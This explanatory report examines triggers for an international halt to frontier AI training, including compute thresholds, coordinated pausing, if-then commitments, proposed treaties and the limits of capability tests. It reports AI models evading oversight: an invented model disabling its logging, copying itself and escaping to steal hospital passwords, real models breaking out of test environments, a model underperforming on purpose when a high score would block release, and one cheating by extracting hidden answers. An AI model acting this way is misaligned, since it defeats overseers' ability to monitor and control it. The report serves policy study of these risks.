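# AI incidents and tested capabilities as triggers for an international halt to frontier AI training

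## What is a trigger for an international training halt?

A trigger for an international training halt is a condition, agreed in advance, that requires the parties to halt or to decide whether to halt once it is met. The halt is a temporary or open-ended stop to the training of new frontier models, the AI models at or near the highest general capability of their time. Some researchers and campaigners want governments to agree on such a halt before they need it and to tie it to a trigger. The trigger could be a test result, such as a finding that a model can guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, or an event, such as an AI system knocking out a hospital network. In early December 2026, no international agreement to halt frontier training was in force, with or without a trigger.

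### What a halt would stop

A developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic makes a frontier model in stages. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) explains that the first stage, pretraining, takes the most time and money, and that the model acquires its basic abilities in this stage as the developer runs a vast body of data through it. Shorter rounds of training then shape how the model behaves. The developer also runs capability evaluations, which are structured tests of what the model can do, usually before release. Meanwhile, staff use the model inside the company, sometimes for research on its successor. Finally, the developer releases the model, either by giving customers access over the internet or by publishing the weights (the numbers that training produced), which anyone can then download and nobody can recall.

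A training halt affects only the early part of that sequence. Anthropic provided a small example on 30 November 2026, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, delayed the pretraining of the company's next model from November to January. Smaller-scale research inside the company continued, according to UA.News. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* describes a trial rule that Amodei also announced. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. That rule covers internal use, which a delay to pretraining does not affect.

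Models already on the market also stay available during a halt. William Fithian and Wesley Holliday of the University of California, Berkeley, explain this in the Nautilus interview *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. They and their co-authors propose that, for perhaps ten years, manufacturers stop making chips capable of training frontier models and make "inference-only" chips instead. These chips run existing models efficiently but are impractical for training new ones.

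In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) use "Halt" more broadly, to mean a global moratorium on both developing and deploying frontier systems. They use "Off Switch" for the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure that would let the world halt on demand, and they think states should build it even while disagreeing about whether to use it.

If a model in public use causes an accident, a halt in the narrow sense stops all training and so prevents a stronger successor, but the model itself keeps running until somebody withdraws it under a separate order.

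### The parts of a trigger

Policy papers more often use the term "threshold" than "trigger". *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) defines a threshold as a predefined point above which further safeguards become necessary. The 166 experts surveyed generally agreed that different thresholds should determine whether a system needs more scrutiny, whether it needs more safeguards, whether development should pause, and whether the developer may deploy it. A trigger for a halt is a threshold for pausing development. Most of the experts wanted companies to disclose a breach publicly and inform key stakeholders, but they did not agree on what else a company should do.

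In the survey, a "capability threshold" covers both what a model can do and how good its safeguards are, while a "red line" is a capability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards. A capability trigger, which is met when tests show that a model can do a specified dangerous thing, is closer to a red line. Negotiators who overlooked this difference would discover their disagreement only when a developer announced that its model could design a pathogen but had a very good filter to prevent it from doing so for users.

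Every trigger starts from a signal, an observation that the parties have described in advance. Someone then has to confirm it. The developer will usually know first, but Schuett and colleagues found wide agreement that companies may underestimate risks, deliberately or otherwise, to stay below a threshold. An outside body could confirm the signal instead, but states would have to create one. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports that around 400 scientists called for a similar international body in October 2026, which would set standards for containing AI systems and keep a registry of significant security incidents.

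Confirmation is followed by a decision and then by the halt itself, which has to reach the data centres and be visible to the other parties. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) divides this work into governance (writing the rules), enforcement and verification, and compares these to a tax system's code, withholding at source and audits. People would ignore the rules without enforcement and cheat quietly without verification. In one pause proposal, described in an account published by Fudan University, frontier laboratories in several countries would stop at the same time, under the same conditions and subject to verification, because a laboratory that stopped alone would fall behind and achieve little.

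Last, the parties need conditions for resuming training. The simplest is a fixed date. Anthropic's delay combines a minimum of six weeks with a condition, since Amodei said he would extend it if progress on security was unsatisfactory by January. Barnett and Scher propose a much stricter condition. Their moratorium would last until the field had justified confidence that progress could resume without catastrophic risk, which they think might take decades. A government deciding whether to sign will care about the conditions for resuming as much as about the trigger, because they determine whether a false alarm halts training for a month or for decades.

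Triggers differ in how much discretion they leave to the parties. An automatic trigger starts the halt once the signal is confirmed, with no further vote. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe the extreme version, hardware that shuts down a large cluster of chips once it exceeds a set limit. No one can stall such a mechanism, and it doesn't depend on political courage. But it is also hard to correct quickly, so states will probably accept it only for signals that an instrument or an inspector can count. A discretionary trigger requires the parties to meet, perhaps within three days, and decide whether to halt. It can handle a vaguer signal, such as "a serious loss of control", but a party that wants to continue training need only vote no. Its strength therefore depends on the default if the parties fail to agree. The trigger is nearly automatic if training stays halted until they vote to resume,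 but very weak if training continues until they vote to stop.

### What existed in December 2026

The nearest thing to an international text on such a trigger is Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed on 9 November. The developers commit to mechanisms for shutting down model operations within their control, "including during training and internal use". The signatories also recognise the value of sharing timely information on serious incidents and early signs of serious harm, but the declaration does not tie shutdowns to either. It names no international authority with the power to order a suspension, and it has no sanctions or binding deadlines, as Diario Huarpe's *OpenAI y Microsoft respaldan un pacto global* points out. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris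 Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained that it lacks teeth. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

Washington and Beijing agreed in September to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, but it has no rule for deciding what to do after a warning. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* wondered whether "incident" would mean a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. When the two presidents met on 19 November, Xi Jinping called for more communication on AI safety risks,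 but the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), mentions no halt. Donald Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

Companies have stopped without an international agreement requiring them to. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September after an internal model got around its safeguards and reached the internet, whereas Amodei stressed that no incident caused Anthropic's delay. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the accord, which six American companies signed in September, as a set of voluntary commitments.

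### From compute to harm

The possible signals form a line from early to late, and an invented model, Heron, can travel along it.

Heron's developer plans a training run of 3 × 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP), the calculations used to train a model, on a cluster that performs a steady 10²⁰ per second. Under the rules that Al Ramiah and colleagues discuss, a cluster of that speed or a run of 10²⁵ FLOP might bring closer scrutiny. Heron passes 10²⁵ FLOP after about 28 hours and finishes on the thirty-fifth day. A compute threshold, or limit on training calculations, can therefore take effect on the second day, or before the run begins if inspectors look at the cluster. A standing ban on runs above 10²⁵ FLOP would need no trigger. But on the second day nobody knows what Heron will be able to do. Compute is an indirect proxy for danger, as Al Ramiah and colleagues concede, and a fixed limit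 becomes outdated as developers learn to get the same ability from fewer calculations.

In the eighth week, evaluators test Heron on a copy of a company network, and it breaks in without help in seven of ten attempts. This is evidence of capability, but it provides little information about whether Heron would attack anyone unasked or whether the safeguards planned for release would hold, and none about abilities the evaluators did not think to test. Pretraining is also over by then, so a halt would stop the training of Heron's successor but leave Heron on the company's servers. A capability test could trigger a halt before then only if the developer ran it during training.

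Two weeks later, in a sealed test, Heron is given a dull maintenance job. Without being asked, it switches off the program that logs its actions and copies itself to a second machine. This is dangerous behaviour, which differs from capability because it concerns what the model tends to do without instructions. However, it happened in only 3 of 400 runs, and the developer's engineers suspect that an oddity of the test caused it.

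In the fifth month, while staff are using Heron internally, it escapes through a badly configured server and obtains passwords for a hospital group. An engineer on the night shift notices strange traffic and cuts the connection. This is a near miss, an event that would have caused serious harm if not for luck or someone's intervention. There is no longer any question of whether the test was realistic, but it is still unclear how much harm Heron would have done. For now, only the company knows about the incident.

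After release, a criminal gang uses Heron to lock hospital computers in one region for three days, and patients die. Heron's contribution is less certain than the harm itself, since the gang had other tools and some skill. Months later, attackers use the same method to take down power grids in several countries. By then hardly anyone doubts the danger, but a halt can only prevent something worse.

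At each step, Heron's observers need to infer less, but they also have less time to act on what they know. Real cases will not keep to this order. Harm can occur without a near miss before it, and a test can become a real incident. The scientists who wrote in October did so after models had broken out of poorly sealed test environments and compromised outside systems.

Leaving legal definitions aside, an incident is an event in which an AI system has caused harm in the world or nearly done so. This covers Heron's story from the fifth month on, and an incident trigger is met at some point in that period. A warning shot is an event, short of global catastrophe, that makes a larger future danger visible to the public and to governments. Whether an event is a warning shot therefore depends on who hears of it and what they conclude. Heron's escape to the hospital passwords is a near miss even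 if the company suppresses the report, but it becomes a warning shot only if the news gets out and people take it seriously. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urges governments not to wait for "another warning shot", and so treats earlier events as warnings already given. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) likewise bases part of its case on AI systems that had recently circumvented testing safeguards. A treaty cannot oblige its parties to be alarmed, so an incident trigger has to refer to the event, not the reaction.

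### False alarms and missed signals

A false alarm is a trigger that fires without the danger. A missed signal is a danger that does not fire the trigger.

A false alarm leaves very expensive computing hardware idle and delays whatever good the next models would have done. Any company that stops while others continue loses ground; OpenAI said its September pause hurt its competitive position. A false alarm also weakens the agreement, because a government that has stopped once for nothing will be slower to stop again, especially if it suspects that a rival raised the alarm to catch up. Still, a developer can restart training after a false alarm. After a missed signal, training continues, and everyone may feel safer than they should because there was no alarm. If the danger is a model that people can no longer control, there may be no later chance to correct the mistake.

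This asymmetry argues for a sensitive trigger, but a sensitive trigger would cause many needless halts. In an invented example, 20 of 1,000 frontier models are dangerous, and a test catches 90% of the dangerous models but wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones. The test sounds rather good, yet it would raise 18 true alarms and 98 false ones, so about five halts in six would be needless. If each justified halt averts a disaster, halting at every alarm is still worthwhile as long as one disaster does more harm than about five and a half needless halts (98 ÷ 18), which is surely true of the disasters at issue here. But this calculation assumes that false alarms don't affect how governments respond to later ones. No group of governments would stay in the agreement through 98 needless halts, or even five in a row. The parties' patience is therefore more likely than the balance of harms to limit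 how sensitive a trigger can be.

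## How would a halt triggered by tested capabilities work?

Alaga and Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, propose in *Coordinated pausing* (2023) that frontier developers agree in advance how to respond when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Whenever one developer's model showed a sufficiently dangerous capability, all of them would pause work on similar models until they had dealt with the danger. Alaga and Schuett want such pauses to be rare, and consider them so intrusive that they may be appropriate only where remedies after the harm would be insufficient.

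### Coordinated pausing

The first of the scheme's five steps is to test every frontier model for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities, manipulating people or developing biological weapons. A model fails a test if it has the dangerous capability.

In the second step, the developer of the failed model pauses four activities:

- Development: it stops training and fine-tuning the failed model, and stops or postpones training runs for similar models.
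- Deployment: it does not release the failed model or similar ones.
- Access: it restricts the use of similar models that it has already released. A developer cannot do this once it has published a model's weights, so Alaga and Schuett would have participants keep the weights of frontier models to themselves.
- Publication of related research: it holds back findings that would help others build a model with the same capability. Alaga and Schuett lean towards pausing the research itself too, but are less certain about that.

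This goes beyond a training halt, since customers could lose access to models they already use.

In the third step, the other developers learn of the failure and pause the same activities for their own similar models. They might hear of it from the developer whose model failed, a public announcement or a third party such as an auditor. In the fourth step, during the pause, the developer of the failed model isolates it, guards it against theft and investigates why it failed. The developer also tries to make the model safer and prepares controls, such as releasing it in stages.

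Finally, work resumes once the developers reach a safety threshold. Alaga and Schuett suggest that this threshold might be higher than the danger threshold, so that a model has to pass harder and more varied tests than the ones it failed. Otherwise a developer could train away the one behaviour the test detected and restart within days.

A pause could also lead to a sudden jump in capability when it ends, if developers spend it improving their algorithms on small models and then combine those improvements with large-scale computing power. Alaga and Schuett therefore want the restrictions to slow capabilities research itself. That is hard to do while also encouraging safety research, because some safety techniques make models more capable. Alaga and Schuett suggest limiting the data and computing power available for safety work during a pause.

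They propose no figure for the danger threshold, which should be very high because pausing is so disruptive, but low enough to catch dangerous models. They also do not define which models count as "similar", although they mention architecture, size, training data and compute as possible criteria. The definition determines whether a failed test leads to an international training halt or to something closer to a product recall. Most frontier language models are transformers, so a definition by architecture would halt nearly the whole industry, while a definition by training data might halt only the developer that failed. Compute would be the easiest criterion to check, but it would also stop models that were built differently and may not share the danger.

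### A test failed on a Monday

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme. Heron, the invented model from the previous section, illustrates how they differ. In its eighth week, Heron broke into a copy of a company network in seven of ten attempts. Suppose this happens on a Monday and counts as failing the test. Heron's developer has one competitor in the same country and another abroad, both training similar models. Alaga and Schuett set no deadlines, so the days are invented too.

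In the voluntary version, Heron's developer may have run the test itself, and nobody can force it to act on Monday. The public expects it to publish the result before releasing Heron. If it publishes on Thursday, outside researchers can examine the result and press all three companies to pause, but each company decides for itself whether to stop and for how long. If the developer keeps quiet, the others will find out only from a whistleblower. Alaga and Schuett regard this version as a stopgap, although it is the easiest to start and can adapt quickly when a model proves more or less dangerous than expected.

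The three companies have signed a contract called a pausing agreement. An outside auditor runs the test, and on Monday Heron's developer must stop fine-tuning the model and notify the other two companies, which then stop work on similar models. The companies monitor one another. If the foreign competitor claims its model is not similar, an independent arbitrator settles the dispute. If the competitor loses and still carries on, it owes a penalty, though it could decide that the penalty is worth paying. The companies decide together when to resume.

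With a mutual auditor, all three companies contract with the same testing organisation. The auditor discovers the failure on Monday and tells all three, because each gave it permission in advance to warn the others, so Heron's developer can't delay the news. All three pause, and none may resume until the auditor agrees. This version comes close to what Alaga and Schuett call the sweet spot between desirable and feasible, though in 2023 they thought only one organisation, ARC Evals (now METR), could do the job. They also doubt that developers would readily give one auditor the power to cost them billions of dollars. Companies could hire different auditors instead, but then a company that had fallen behind might try to trigger a pause to catch up.

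In the legally required version, Heron's developer must hire an external auditor, pause when Heron fails and notify a regulator immediately. On Monday the regulator alerts the domestic competitor and asks it to suspend similar work. The auditor investigates with the developer's cooperation and advises the regulator, which decides when work may resume and can fine a company that disobeys. Alaga and Schuett think that governments should eventually adopt this version, because it is the only one in which a democratically legitimate body takes part in the decision. However, legislation takes time, developers may lobby to weaken it, and a government may expect its regulator to go easy on the industry.

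The weak point in all four versions is a foreign competitor, which pauses only if it chooses to, has signed a contract, or is bound by a similar law in its own country. In 2023 Alaga and Schuett thought Chinese companies were unlikely to catch up during a pause in the United States, partly because they expected pauses to be short. That reason would not apply to a halt lasting years.

Antitrust law is another obstacle, particularly for the pausing agreement. Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements between companies that restrict competition. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Antitrust Act prohibits unreasonable restraints of trade, and Alaga and Schuett warn that courts may not accept public benefit as a defence. Competitors that agree to stop making a product are restricting output, even if their reasons are good, and a joint vote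 on when to resume raises the same concern.

The companies could reduce the antitrust risk by committing independently and having an auditor pass the warnings between them. They should also avoid sharing commercially sensitive information or retaliating against developers that refuse to take part. Alaga and Schuett, who say they are not antitrust experts, recommend getting a specialist legal opinion and mention that other industries have received exemptions on matters of public importance. A legal duty to pause should largely avoid the problem, since the companies would be obeying a regulator rather than making a deal with each other.

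### If-then commitments and tripwires

Holden Karnofsky has tried to specify which capabilities should count as dangerous enough to require a response. His *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) sets out the general framework. An if-then commitment has the form "if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place". Capability X is the tripwire, and the developer promises to delay deployment or development if the safeguards are not ready.

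In Karnofsky's main example, the tripwire is the ability to advise a malicious person on making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The person has a college education but no relevant expertise, has perhaps $50,000 and six months, and would have a better than 10% chance of success with the model's help. A developer with such a model may release it only if even a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice from the released version. It must also store the weights so securely that terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. If it cannot meet both conditions, it should not deploy the model or even keep it. Since a developer should not create a model that it should not keep, Karnofsky infers that it would probably have to pause development when warning signs appear, before the model reaches the tripwire.

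People who disagree about how soon dangerous AI will arrive can still sign such a commitment. Those who expect it soon think the safeguards will be needed shortly, while sceptics expect to pay for little more than some tests. Karnofsky does not think the method suits every risk. Harms that build up through many small incidents may be too hard to anticipate, so it may be better to respond as they appear.

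*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) gives five criteria for choosing tripwires. The capability must be connected to a plausible threat. The safeguards it requires must be potentially difficult to implement, because a developer can adopt easy ones straight away. The possible damage must be very high. The description must be precise enough to guide the design of "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could run in practice. Finally, the capability must be one that might emerge relatively soon.

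Karnofsky's criterion for damage was a "nontrivial" likelihood of a catastrophe costing society more than $100 billion, or a "substantial" likelihood of one costing more than $10 billion. He doesn't assign probabilities to these words. To illustrate with made-up probabilities, a 2% chance of losing $100 billion and a 20% chance of losing $10 billion both give an expected loss of $2 billion. In principle, the safeguards should reduce expected damage by more than they cost, including the cost of delaying useful applications. The estimate should also allow for how society would respond. For example, Karnofsky suggests that banks might improve their fraud detection after a few early incidents and so prevent most of the damage.

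He proposes six candidates:

- A model could advise a non-expert on producing and releasing a chemical or biological weapon as effectively as a human expert could.
- A model could enable moderately resourced state programmes to develop weapons of mass destruction at least as well as a well-funded team of top experts could in 2023.
- A model could dramatically increase the number of people whom a professional persuasion campaign wins over per dollar spent.
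- A model could raise a moderately resourced state's remote cyber operations to the level of the top intelligence services.
- A model could dramatically speed up the discovery or exploitation of valuable new software vulnerabilities.
- A model could do all the work of a top AI company's main research teams at similar cost, or otherwise make AI progress dramatically faster than it was in 2022–2024.

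Karnofsky offers these tripwires as a starting point for debate and admits that the argument about damage is probably weaker for the two cyber tripwires than for some of the others. He also discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has financial exposure to Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

Not all six tripwires would lead to a halt. For persuasion, he thinks the best response might in some cases be to let everyone use the model, so that people willing to break the rules gain no advantage. At the other extreme, he thinks that before a model reaches the tripwire for automated AI research, it might be important to have security that can withstand well-resourced state espionage and a plan for detecting models that seek power against their developers' wishes. He adds that the science behind such a plan is young. If these safeguards do not exist when a model approaches the tripwire,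 keeping a promise to have them in place would in effect require a halt.

### Extending the halt to states

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a binding "conditional AI safety treaty" between states. A model would come under the treaty if its training exceeded a compute threshold, but this would lead only to audits. AI safety institutes, the public bodies that several governments have created to test advanced models, would examine the model at intervals during training, with access to its inner workings. If the institutes found that it posed an unacceptable risk, the states would have to ensure that its development was paused. The treaty would ideally cover both military and civilian models, and Scholefield and colleagues think it can be effective only if the United States and China join.

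They let the institutes set the compute threshold. The international proposals they reviewed range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, whereas existing and attempted laws use 10²⁵ or 10²⁶. Heron's cluster performs 10²¹ FLOP in ten seconds and 10²⁶ in between eleven and twelve days. A threshold of 10²¹ would therefore bring a great many harmless models under audit. If the threshold were 10²⁶ and audits began only when the run crossed it, about a third of Heron's training would go unexamined.

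The institutes would also decide what counts as unacceptable. A reader of *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* (2024), where the idea first appeared, complained that this left the crucial details for others to work out later. The complaint is fair, though a treaty that fixed the danger point in its text might soon be out of date. An earlier version of the article, *There Is a Solution to AI's Existential Risk Problem*, argues for preparing the framework in advance because another breakthrough on the scale of the transformer might leave only a few months' warning.

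A more serious gap is that the proposal doesn't settle who bears the burden of proof. Scholefield and colleagues write that the institutes should be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but the duty to pause applies when they determine that it does. An institute could easily be in neither position, for example if it found worrying signs in Heron but couldn't show that Heron is dangerous. Heron's training would then stop if the developer had to prove safety, but continue if the institute had to prove danger. Negotiators would have to choose between these rules, and the choice probably matters more than the compute threshold.

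The institutes would also have to trust one another's results, because each may be able to run its most intrusive tests only on models developed in its own country. The United States would then rely on a Chinese institution to report that a Chinese company's model was too dangerous to develop further, and China would rely on an American institution for American models. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that inspections by an international body could reduce suspicion. In early 2025 China had no official safety institute, although five Chinese institutions together did similar work.

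Scientists from China and the West have endorsed a list of things that AI systems should never do. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between them, produced it in Beijing in March 2024. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains five red lines:

- No system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance.
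- No system should act to increase its power and influence unduly.
- No system should substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction or to violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
- No system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines.

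The red line on power concerns what a system does, while the others mainly concern what it can do or help people to do. A capability test is therefore a poor way to check whether a system has crossed it, and inspectors would have to watch how the system behaves. The scientists place the burden of proof on developers, who should demonstrate that their systems will not cross the lines. A later IDAIS statement, in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, specifies that developers must demonstrate this to their domestic authorities. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, speaking at the first of the dialogues, on developers that cannot: "they cannot build or deploy their systems. Full stop." On this view a halt needs no trigger, because training is forbidden until the developer has shown that its system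 will not cross the lines.

To enforce the lines, IDAIS would have governments register training runs above certain compute or capability thresholds. Countries would gain access to global markets only if an international audit found that their domestic rules met a common standard. The Beijing statement does not specify what should happen to a model that is already in use when it is found to have crossed a line.

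### Halting first or adding safeguards

These proposals differ in what the developer must do when a model fails a test. Suppose that Heron's developer already has a filter that blocks requests for help with cyberattacks. Under coordinated pausing, the developer stops training anyway, and other people examine the filter during the pause. Under an if-then commitment, it switches the filter on and stops training only if the filter is not good enough or the weights are not secure. A well-prepared developer could therefore cross every tripwire on Karnofsky's list under such a commitment without pausing training.

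Most company frameworks resemble the if-then commitment. The company versions below, from 2023 and 2024, are those that Carnegie Endowment describes.

| Source | Condition | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Alaga and Schuett | A model fails a capability test | Halt, then build safeguards |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Safety institutes find an unacceptable risk | Halt |
| IDAIS | A developer cannot show that a system will stay within the red lines | No development or deployment |
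| Karnofsky | A model has a tripwire capability | Add safeguards; halt if they are not ready |
| OpenAI | Risk remains "high" after safeguards | No release, but development continues |
| OpenAI | Risk remains "critical" after safeguards | No further development |
| Google DeepMind | A model reaches a warning level before safeguards are ready | Put work on hold or add further protocols |
| Anthropic | Capabilities outstrip safeguards | Pause training until safeguards catch up |

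OpenAI measured risk after safeguards, so a good enough safeguard could keep even a very capable model below the level at which development had to stop. The "or" in Google DeepMind's wording allowed the company to respond without stopping. In 2024, sixteen companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model "in the extreme" case where no safeguard could keep its risk below their thresholds. They said governments should have a say in setting the thresholds, but the companies themselves would decide whether that case had arisen.

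*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* defines the term more strictly, so that development or deployment must halt until the safeguards are in place. Its example is a hypothetical commitment, written in 2020, to pause if AI showed what looked like deceptive or misaligned behaviour. Models have since met or nearly met such conditions, and the post concludes that companies should pause now. A sceptic could reply that anyone writing in 2020 would have chosen the conditions badly, having never seen such models. Even so, the example exposes a weakness, because a company that may rewrite its tripwires can move them each time a model comes close.

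The difference matters beyond the companies because lawmakers have used these frameworks as a model. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes them as a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic originally committed to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outstripped its safety procedures, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. This was the closest a leading developer had come to imposing a training halt on itself. Anthropic removed the pledge in version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the old rule as a binary trigger and the new approach as more flexible.

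Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem, since the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one pauses while others carry on with weak safeguards, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. The company also blamed a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

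Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. One of its thresholds is a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. At that point, Anthropic plans ambitious security research, comprehensive logging of its own AI development, systematic checks for dangerous tendencies and published reports that outsiders review. It recommends a stricter standard for the industry, under which every frontier developer should make a strong argument that its model will not cause a catastrophe, either by itself or through outside users, thieves or insiders. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following such recommendations alone, and its plans for this threshold do not include a halt. Instead, it publishes a report every three to six months explaining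 whether it thinks the benefits of training and deploying its models justify the risks.

The argument is reasonable, since a pause by one company would not stop others from developing dangerous models. But it gives little weight to how a pause might influence other companies. Alaga and Schuett expect that once several developers had paused, even competitors that run no tests could face strong public pressure to stop. For that pressure to build, one developer would have to pause before the others.

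Anthropic still has commitments aimed at following the industry-wide recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. In 2024, Karnofsky had already suggested an escape clause that would let a company drop its commitments if a developer not bound by them was close to building more capable models. Conditions like these protect a careful company from careless ones, but they could also keep everyone training. If every developer made its halt depend on the others, none would stop, even if all were willing, until someone they all trusted could confirm that the rest had stopped.

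## Can capability tests give the signal reliably?

A capability trigger depends on a test that detects the danger before training ends. Results from 2025 and 2026 show that a model can score low on such a test and still be dangerous, or score high without helping anyone do much harm. A low score is usually weaker evidence than a high one, because a capable model can score low for several unrelated reasons.

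### Drawing out what a model can do

A model working on a long task writes out its reasoning and actions in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Testers usually cap the number of tokens per task, partly to keep models comparable, but a low cap can make a model look much less capable than it is. In *More compute, more capability*, the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government, estimated the length of hacking task that the best models complete 80% of the time. It measured length by how long a skilled person would need. The estimate rose from about 2 hours with a cap of 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with a cap of 50 million.

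The gap arises because the number of tokens a model needs for a task rises roughly in proportion to the time a person would need, so a low token cap cuts off the longest tasks first. One of AISI's tests, a simulated network attack called The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model AISI tested could finish it with a cap below 30 million tokens.

Suppose a treaty halted training once a model could do eight-hour hacking tasks. The same model would be far below that threshold with the smaller token budget and far above it with the larger one, so the treaty would have to specify a budget. The parties would also have to keep raising it, or the test could miss more of what models can do as they approached the threshold. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested up to 12 models on seven sets of tasks and found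 that a fixed budget can increasingly understate what models can do as they advance.

The right budget also depends on which attackers the parties fear. McFadyen and colleagues point out that large budgets show what a well-resourced attacker could achieve, while small ones show what people with less money could do. A test for state-level cyber operations should have a much larger budget than one for petty crime.

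On one set of health questions, extra tokens beyond the usual budget did not improve any model's results. AISI thinks more computation helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code. Tests with too small a token budget are therefore probably more likely to underestimate a model's hacking ability than its ability to give medical or scientific advice, though one set of health questions is weak evidence.

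A model can also fail a test because of an unrelated obstacle, such as a CAPTCHA or a broken server. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) suggests having people clear such obstacles by hand in a small number of trials, because the aim is to find the best a model can do, not its average. A test for a halt should have the same aim, since an attacker can also clear such obstacles for the model.

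### Models that recognise a test

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell 413 transcripts of tests from 333 transcripts of real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.89 means that, given one transcript of each kind, the model would rate the test as more test-like about 89% of the time. The newest model from each of the three large American developers in the study scored higher than its predecessors.

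Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so their result shows that models can recognise tests, but not whether they do so unprompted or behave differently as a result. A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual because it thinks someone is watching, or worse because it thinks nothing in a simulation has consequences, so test results could err in either direction.

There is some evidence that models reason unprompted about whether they are being tested. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) follows up September 2025 work with Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation. It examines a phase of training meant to make the o3 model more capable, before any safety training. Alignment tests check how a model chooses to behave, and capability tests check what it can do. During that training phase, the share of alignment tests in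 which the model wrote that it was probably in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. On capability tests, the share remained at zero.

That zero is only partly reassuring for a capability trigger. The model also reasoned more broadly about how someone might grade or monitor the task, and this habit increased on both kinds of test. In one alignment test, designed to detect deliberate underperformance, the model learned that a high score would count against its release. The share of runs in which it misbehaved rose from 1.7% at the end of that training phase to 10.8% in the released version. OpenAI describes such increases as rare, but a halt trigger would penalize a high score in a similar way. A model that underperforms in one run out of ten will not fool testers who look at its best attempts, but one that did so consistently might.

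Sometimes a test produces no usable result. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to assess one frontier model's alignment because the model so often mentioned that it was being tested. A forum post, *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, identifies the evaluator as Apollo Research. A treaty would need a rule for inconclusive tests. If they count as passes, a model that recognises every test can never set off the trigger, but if they count as failures, the parties may have to halt over a model about which they have learned nothing.

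### When the tests are too easy

Testers also run out of hard tasks. The research organisation METR (2026) had this problem in June when it tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a human would need to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

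METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting cheating as success gave more than 270 hours, far beyond what METR's tasks can reliably measure. Discarding the affected attempts gave 71 hours, but left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. If a treaty had set its limit at 40 hours, about a working week, the parties would have had to halt training under the last two methods but not under the first.

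METR did not regard any of the three figures as robust. It judged from the long-term trend and other scores OpenAI had shared that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. This conclusion may well be right, but an experienced evaluator's judgement is harder to defend to a suspicious foreign government than a measurement.

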